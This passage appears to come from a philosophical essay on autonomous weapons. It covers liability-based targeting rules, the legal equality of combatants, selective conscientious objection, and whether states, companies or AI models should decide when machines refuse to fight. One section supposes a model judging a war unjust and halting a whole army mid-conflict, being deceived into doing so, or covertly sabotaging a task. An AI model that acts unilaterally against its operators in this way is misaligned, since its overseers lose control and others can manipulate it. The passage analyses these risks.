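| Anthropic's exclusion | Not if it runs on Claude | Yes |
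| Liability rule | No | No |

The right-hand column matters more now because armies already use software to recommend targets on a large scale. Only the liability rule would change anything there.

### A right to kill, or only immunity?

If a supplier defends "any lawful use" by saying that the law gives soldiers a right to kill, it may be claiming too much. *Reduced Legal Equality of Combatants in War* (2021) argues that the law gives them only immunity from punishment. The article accepts the revisionist view that a German soldier who invaded Poland had no right to shoot the Poles who resisted him. It still thinks that nobody should prosecute him for it if he obeyed the rules on how to fight. It gives five reasons, which are meant to work together:

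1. Law has to use general rules. Many soldiers on the unjust side have an excuse, and no court could investigate them all.
2. Soldiers can follow a simple rule about sparing civilians more easily than one that requires them to judge the war.
3. Soldiers who expected punishment would be slower to surrender, as McMahan also fears.
4. A lasting peace would be almost impossible if the victors put enemy soldiers on trial merely for fighting.
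5. States want loyal soldiers, and they have a duty to protect them from biased enemy judges.

The philosopher Victor Tadros objects to arguments like the third because he thinks the law should not permit wrongful acts just to avoid giving people bad incentives. The article's reply is that the law can give someone immunity for an act without permitting it. A diplomat who commits a crime abroad has still done wrong, even if the local courts cannot try her.

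This is a good reply, but the article's claim about existing law is weaker. The article argues that the combatants' "right" to fight in Article 43 of Additional Protocol I cannot mean merely that they have no duty to refrain, since IHL does not forbid civilians to fight either. But a freedom that everyone has is still a freedom, so the argument shows only that Article 43 would add little if read that way, not that the reading is wrong. The article also concedes that lawyers widely speak of a privilege to kill, and it calls for the law to state more clearly that unjust combatants violate their victims' rights.

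The proposal to reduce equality in law separates two questions that "any lawful use" treats as one: what soldiers should be punished for, and what a machine should be built to do. Most of the five reasons concern punishing people, so they don't apply to a machine, which does not fear a trial and which no victor needs to forgive. Programming it not to fire on the volunteer would not take immunity away from any soldier. The reason about simple rules still applies in part, because a machine could apply complicated rules but would still have difficulty determining which side was just.

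### The case for leaving the choice to states

The law of armed conflict is public and binds both sides in a war to much the same rules. So each army can tell its soldiers what the enemy's machines are allowed to do to them, and each can complain about violations in terms the other has accepted. Austria warned in September that many different national approaches could undermine international law. Private rules would add to the confusion, particularly if a company could change them with a software update.

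States also have a better claim than companies to make rules about killing. Voters can remove some governments, and all governments must answer to other states, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners and customers. *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, likewise puts the responsibility on governments.

This argument is decisive against a company that lets its machines attack people whom the law protects, but weaker against one that refuses to help with some lawful attacks, because the law never requires those attacks. The states that adopted Additional Protocol I in 1977 were also writing mainly for human armies, and Eggert thinks machines need their own, stricter law.

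### Soldiers can refuse a war

A selective conscientious objector is someone who would fight in some wars but refuses to fight in a particular one. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria wrote in 1539 that a subject must not fight in a war that seems to him patently unjust, even if his prince orders him to and even if his conscience is mistaken.

His view has mostly not become law. Courts in most countries protect only people who object to all wars, and the US Supreme Court took this position in *Gillette v. United States* in 1971. Soldiers must refuse to commit war crimes, but few legal systems let them refuse to fight in an illegal war.

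Some people still refuse to fight in particular wars. Many American Catholics did so during the Vietnam War, and some Israelis have refused to serve in Lebanon or the West Bank. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the presidents of Ukraine and Estonia urged Russian soldiers not to take part. The philosopher John Rawls thought states should allow such selective objection because it may stop a government from continuing an unjust war.

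A machine that obeys only the law of armed conflict would remove this obstacle. It would refuse to bomb a hospital, but it would fight in any war as long as its targets were lawful. Adding the international crime of aggression to its rules would probably not help, because that crime applies to leaders, not to the soldiers who carry out their orders.

Soldiers' ability to refuse is only a weak check on unjust wars. Governments have fought many such wars with human armies, and most soldiers go when they are told to. Refusal can also weaken a country that is defending itself, which is one reason governments resist it. But the check still has some value, because a government that sends people to war has to persuade or threaten a great many of them, and some will desert or surrender early. A government with enough machines needs far fewer people to cooperate.

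### Should a company or a model judge the war?

The people who build military AI could supply some of the missing refusals. Engineers need no public mandate to decline to work on a weapon, just as soldiers need none to refuse to fight. A company that turns down a contract before a war is much like a person who refuses to enlist.

Switching off a system during a war is different, because one decision could disable a whole army. Suppose a country is fighting a just war with 100,000 soldiers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the war is unjust and refusing to fight. If they decide independently, about 10,000 refuse and the rest keep fighting. If a single model with the same error rate controls 100,000 machines, there is a 10% chance that they all stop. Real soldiers' mistakes are not independent either, because they hear the same news and talk to one another, but they seldom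 all refuse at once.

A model could also be deceived, either by its own government or by the enemy. An enemy that used false evidence to convince the model that the war was unjust could defeat an army without fighting. A company's managers could take more time to check the evidence, but they rarely see secret intelligence, and they may have commercial reasons to please one government or avoid offending another.

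These dangers count against letting a model or its maker stop an army in the middle of a war. They count much less against refusals that a company announces before it signs a contract, since the government can then buy from someone else. A company could similarly train a model to decline a task openly, without sabotaging it or pretending to do it. The operators could then assign the task to people, who would have to decide whether they were willing to do it.

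The government may easily find another supplier, which weakens this arrangement. OpenAI's agreement came on the same day as the order against Anthropic. Unless several suppliers refuse the same uses, the government loses some time and money, but the people it wants to attack get little protection.

### What if only one side's machines hold fire?

Armies face a similar problem with each other. Suppose the invader and the defenders each have 1,000 soldiers. As in the earlier invented example, 600 of the invader's soldiers are liable, and none of the defenders are. The table assumes that the machines have this information and that no other limits on attacks apply.

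| Who follows the liability rule? | Invaders open to attack | Defenders open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only the defenders | 600 | 1,000 |
| Only the invader | 1,000 | 0 |
| Both sides | 600 | 0 |

If only the defenders follow the rule, they suffer the same handicap as under the combined rule.

The invader's position would make a treaty hard to reach. *Reduced Legal Equality of Combatants in War* compares states to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if both cooperated but each is tempted to cheat. Inspections and penalties can sometimes solve that problem. The liability rule creates a worse one, because an invader that wants to win does not gain even when both sides comply. Compliance would protect 400 of its soldiers, but the invader could not attack any of the defenders and would have to give up the war.

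States might still sign such a treaty in peacetime, before they knew who would attack whom. But once a war began, each would probably tell its machines that its own cause was just.

Enemies can more easily agree to follow a rule in return for each other's compliance if it does not mention the cause of the war. If two armies with similar machines both accepted the ICRC's ban, soldiers on each side would be safer from autonomous weapons, and each government would have something to lose if the agreement collapsed. The agreement is less attractive to a state whose machines are much better than its enemy's.

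There are reasons for restraint besides reciprocity, even in law. Under Additional Protocol I, an army must keep protecting civilians when its enemy does not. A revisionist can make a similar argument for the conscript who is not liable, since he does not control how his government programs its machines. The defenders may therefore owe him restraint, but they should not expect the invader to spare anyone in return.
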